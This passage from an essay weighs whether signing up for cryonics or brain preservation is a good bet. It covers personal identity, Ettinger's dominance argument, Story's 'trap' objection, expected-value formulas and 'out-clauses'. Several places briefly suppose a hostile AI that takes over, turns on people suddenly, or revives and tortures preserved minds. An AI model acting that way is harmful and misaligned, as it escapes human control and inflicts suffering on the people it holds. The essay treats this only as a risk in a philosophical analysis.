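The argument does not establish whether a person would survive both the scan and slow replacement, or neither. Someone who is sure that the scan would kill her could accept every step and conclude that slow replacement would kill her too.

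The surviving original is a problem for the simple view that the upload is you. By Tuesday there are two people with different experiences, so they can't both be the woman who arrived on Monday. Wiley and Koene reply that some imaginable kinds of gradual replacement would also leave an original behind, so duplicates are no reason to prefer one procedure to the other. That seems right, but it leaves open which of the two people the woman will be.

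On the philosopher Derek Parfit's view, she was asking the wrong question. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, where both go on living. Some epilepsy patients have had half their brain removed, and their families say that they survived. If one surviving half is enough, it would be strange to call it death when both halves survive. Parfit concluded that what matters is not identity but Relation R, roughly the continuity of memory, character and intention, which a person can have to two later people at once. On Sunday, then, the woman should care about both of Tuesday's people much as she normally cares about her own future.

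Kent grants that no known fact refutes Parfit, but warns that someone might discover one. Before genetics, people could reasonably have argued that in some societies being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. DNA then provided a further fact, which many people care about. A science of consciousness might likewise find a connection that a person has with only one successor, or doesn't have with any emulation on an ordinary computer.

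In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 54.2 percent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation means death, while 27.5 percent chose survival and 18.4 percent gave another answer. Opinion was more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40.1 percent for death and 35.2 percent for survival. Some respondents may therefore have called uploading death because they doubted that an emulation would feel anything, rather than because they thought a copy would be a different person. In the same survey, only 39.2 percent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. So the 54.2 percent figure probably overstates how many think a *conscious* emulation would be somebody else.

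Cryonics is the low-temperature storage of bodies or brains for later revival. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43 percent of respondents claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves now. It calls this baffling and questions whether they would really be as willing to take a 1 percent chance of dying today as a 1 percent chance of that simulated person dying in 200 years. On Parfit's view, however, it would be reasonable to care somewhat less about the future person, because memories and character change. After several hundred thousand years, a trapped emulation might have almost nothing in common with the person who signed up for preservation.

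Even if the emulation were not the woman herself, it could suffer just as badly, and the moral reason to prevent that would still apply, as it does with strangers. She would also share some responsibility, since the emulation could exist only because she had agreed to preservation.

If the emulation would be a mere copy, she has no selfish reason to fear a bad revival or to want a good one, which removes most of her reason to sign. She would be paying to create a new person, at some risk of giving that person a terrible life.

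### Ettinger's argument

Most people who want preservation expect that they themselves will wake up. Their best-known argument comes from Robert Ettinger, a physics instructor who proposed cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964. He wrote that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", even for someone who doubts what science will achieve, because with bad luck the frozen simply stay dead.

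| | Nobody revives her | Good revival |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses preservation | Dead | A long and good further life |
| She declines | Dead | Dead |

The second column describes a future in which a good revival is available to anyone whose brain still exists. Preservation is at least as good as declining in both columns and better in one, which makes it what game theorists call a weakly dominant choice. The argument is appealing because it needs no probabilities. She should sign as long as a good revival is possible at all, whether its chance is one in a million or 40 percent, the neuroscientists' median estimate for a working emulation from structure alone.

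The table leaves out the price of cryonics and its effect on families. Story puts the price at $80,000 or more, which customers usually pay through life insurance, and adds that preservation may make it harder for a family to mourn. Supporters reply that these drawbacks are tiny compared with the possible benefit. The bioethicist David Shaw compares the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes believing in God worthwhile. Since technology might extend a revived person's life indefinitely, Shaw calls the possible benefit "virtually infinite".

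### What the trap column changes

Story objects that the table leaves out the possibility that a preserved person wakes up in a trap situation, a life that has permanently stopped being worth living and that she cannot end.

| | Nobody revives her | Good revival | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses preservation | Dead | A long and good further life | Worse than dead |
| She declines | Dead | Dead | Dead |

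Declining is better in the last column, so preservation is no longer at least as good in every column, and Ettinger's argument fails. Like Ettinger, Story doesn't need to estimate a probability. He only needs the trap to be a serious possibility. He also has to assume that death isn't the worst thing that can happen to someone, which is consistent with all the major philosophical views about the badness of death.

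A person could be trapped in a bad revival even without a cruel operator. In an earlier essay, Story imagines that preservation damages a woman's brain. Doctors revive her and keep her alive for centuries with severe dementia, unable to enjoy her life.

Story compares his objection to a standard one against Pascal's wager, that believing in God for selfish reasons might send you to hell. The comparison raises another problem for Shaw's argument. If a life that might go on indefinitely counts as a virtually infinite gain, a trap that might go on indefinitely should count as a virtually infinite loss, and weighing one against the other gives no answer.

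Without dominance, preservation could still be a good bet. People sensibly have operations that might leave them worse off. Suppose that *r* is the chance that anyone revives her, *s* the share of revivals that end in a trap, *G* the length of a good revival and *T* the length of a trap. If one year in a trap cancels out one good year, her expected gain from preservation, before costs, is:

*r* × [(1 − *s*)*G* − *sT*]

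This is above zero when:

*s* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *T*)

The chance of revival, *r*, has cancelled out. Doubts about the technology make preservation worth less money, but they don't change whether it is a good bet, because they reduce the chances of a good and a bad revival by the same proportion. Doubts about whether the emulation would be her have the same effect. Whether preservation is a good bet depends on how often revivals go wrong and how long the bad ones last.

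| Good revival lasts | Trap lasts | Preservation is a good bet if traps make up less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 50 years | 95 percent of revivals |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 50 percent of revivals |
| 1,000 years | 500,000 years | 0.2 percent of revivals |

If a year in a trap is worse than a good year is good, all of these limits are lower.

Nobody has a grounded estimate of *s*. In his earlier essay, Story said that he didn't know how likely a trap was and that it was unclear how anyone could find out. He thought declining preservation was arguably the safer choice, and compared the decision to choosing between a bet that could neither win nor lose and one with unknown chances of winning or losing unknown amounts. By 2024 he took no position on whether preservation could be prudent, but said that those who call traps unlikely owe an argument. The organisations that store people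 today may care about them a great deal, but other people will probably be in charge when revival becomes possible.

One LessWrong commenter, in *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?*, faced the same uncertainty and declined. The commenter reasons that everyone is dead in most futures, while a tiny share of futures are better than that and another tiny share are worse, and couldn't tell which share was larger. Even if cryonics were free and took only a ten-question form, the commenter would ask for cremation, but accepts that someone who dreads death more, or dreads being trapped in a bad revival less, might reasonably choose the opposite. That seems fair, because when nobody can estimate the odds, much depends on how much risk a person will accept.

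### A life she can't judge in advance

Story's second objection is to the good column. Some experiences are transformative, meaning they teach people what something is like and also change what they want. The usual example, from the philosopher L.A. Paul, is having a first child. Someone without children can't know in detail what being a parent is like, and she can't rely on her present goals, such as travelling the world, because the child will probably change them.

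Waking up in the distant future would probably be transformative too. Story compares the woman to someone in 400 BCE deciding whether life in the United States today would be good for them. It might be, but they would have no good way to tell. His point is that she can't confidently call the future good or bad for her, not that she would struggle to fit in, as a refugee might. So, in his view, she shouldn't simply write "a long and good further life" in the table.

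This probably weakens the hopes more than the fears, because severe pain is bad for almost anyone, while what makes a life good depends more on the person's values. But some good things also seem safe to predict. For example, a woman who has been ill for years has reason to expect to enjoy being well.

The operator of an emulation could also alter what a person wants. She might wake up delighted with a life that she would find appalling today, so expecting to be satisfied after revival may not reassure her now.

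Story doesn't think any of this makes preservation irrational. People can choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like, and studies of cryonics customers suggest that curiosity about the future is a common motive. But Ettinger gave a different reason, which was that people who choose preservation have nothing to lose.

### Why would anyone revive her only to mistreat her?

Thau (2020) argues for policies that would increase the number of people using cryonics. According to Story, Thau is one of the few authors who had already noted that cryonics might lead to a trap. A LessWrong post about worse-than-death outcomes argues that this danger is very small, because anyone who wanted to exploit people would have better options than a frozen brain.

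The post first considers a society that wants slaves. If it can revive the dead, it can almost certainly keep the living alive indefinitely and create more people cheaply, so reviving old brains by a complicated method that might not work would be a poor way to get workers. This argument is convincing for a brain in a freezer but less so for a scan, because once a company has paid to make one, a copy costs almost nothing. The woman might therefore be one of the cheapest minds available. A commenter on *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* pictures scans that anyone can download, with children using them to learn to program simulations and web companies making them read every page on the internet to rank search results.

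The post then considers a society or an AI that wants victims, which could create minds that suited its purposes better than hers. The post suggests that a hostile AI might even simulate every possible mind, so minds very like hers would suffer whether or not she had signed. But no computer could run every possible mind, because there are far too many. An AI creating minds from scratch would be extremely unlikely to produce a detailed copy of her by chance, whereas her preserved brain would let it make one.

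New minds would be less useful to the researchers Story worries about, because only a revived person would remember the twenty-first century. But researchers might need only a few such people, so each person would be in less danger if thousands of brains were in storage. Another commenter on *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* points out that someone has to be the first person anyone tries to revive. A new mind couldn't take that person's place either, because the experimenters would need a preserved brain.

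The argument about cheaper options also applies only to people who revive her *in order to* exploit her. In Story's virtual world, the company may have meant to give the man a pleasant afterlife. A company that kept its promise to the woman could still neglect her later or refuse to let her leave.

Another reply in the LessWrong post is that ordinary life already carries this kind of risk. A hostile government or AI could take over while she was in a coma or had advanced dementia, and nobody thinks this makes her present life a mistake. A commenter answers that preservation gives such a disaster more time to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a hostile takeover is 1 in 100,000 each year. The total chance is then about 0.04 percent over 40 years of ordinary life, and about 0.14 percent with another 100 years in storage. The chance of a bad revival is lower, because the hostile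 power would also have to want to revive her.

According to the post, a worse-than-death outcome is extremely unlikely with or without preservation. The reasons it gives make deliberate exploitation less likely than it may first appear, but they don't establish a probability. "Extremely unlikely" might mean one revival in a thousand or one in a billion. If a bad revival lasted 500 times as long as a good one, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would cancel about half of the expected benefit.

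### Instructions to end the preservation

The woman could also sign with conditions. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* proposes an "out-clause" listing the circumstances in which the organisation should take her brain out of storage for good. She might name a dictator's army about to take over the country, or the approach of a hostile AI. At least one preservation company now offers to record such wishes and cremate clients if it expects to lose control of their remains. Its founder says about half of the people asked want this, while the other half want to stay preserved whatever happens.

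The clause works only if there is time to act. An AI that had seemed friendly might turn on people too suddenly for anyone to reach the storage building. Commenters on the proposal add that a new law might forbid the organisation to destroy her brain, or staff centuries later might misread her instructions. They also note that vague wording could give dishonest staff an excuse to get rid of her.

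She might also miss a future she would have enjoyed. One commenter gives the silly example of a world that has been through a nuclear war but where everyone has become telekinetic. The woman can't list good surprises in advance any better than bad ones. Another commenter recommends postponing revival, since a brain can be stored until a bad government falls, an option that cremation rules out. But the stored brain would also be available to whoever takes over next.

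Whether the clause is worth having depends on how its mistakes compare with its successes. Let *f* be the share of traps that it prevents and *e* the share of good revivals that it destroys through false alarms. It helps when:

*f* × *sT* > *e* × (1 − *s*)*G*

Suppose that one revival in a thousand ends in a trap of 500,000 years and the others each give her 1,000 good years. A clause that prevented only a fifth of the traps would be worth having if it destroyed fewer than about a tenth of the good revivals. If traps lasted only 50 years, even a clause that prevented every trap would have to destroy fewer than one good revival in 20,000 to be worth having. So the clause makes most sense for someone whose main fear is a very long trap.

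The clause also has to take effect before anyone scans her, because cremating the brain does not delete an existing scan. Nor does it protect her from a revival that begins well and goes wrong later. She could instead forbid emulation and agree only to the repair of her original brain, which would give her a body that could still die. But as Story notes, that might require machines that rebuild tissue molecule by molecule, and scientists disagree about whether the laws of nature allow them.
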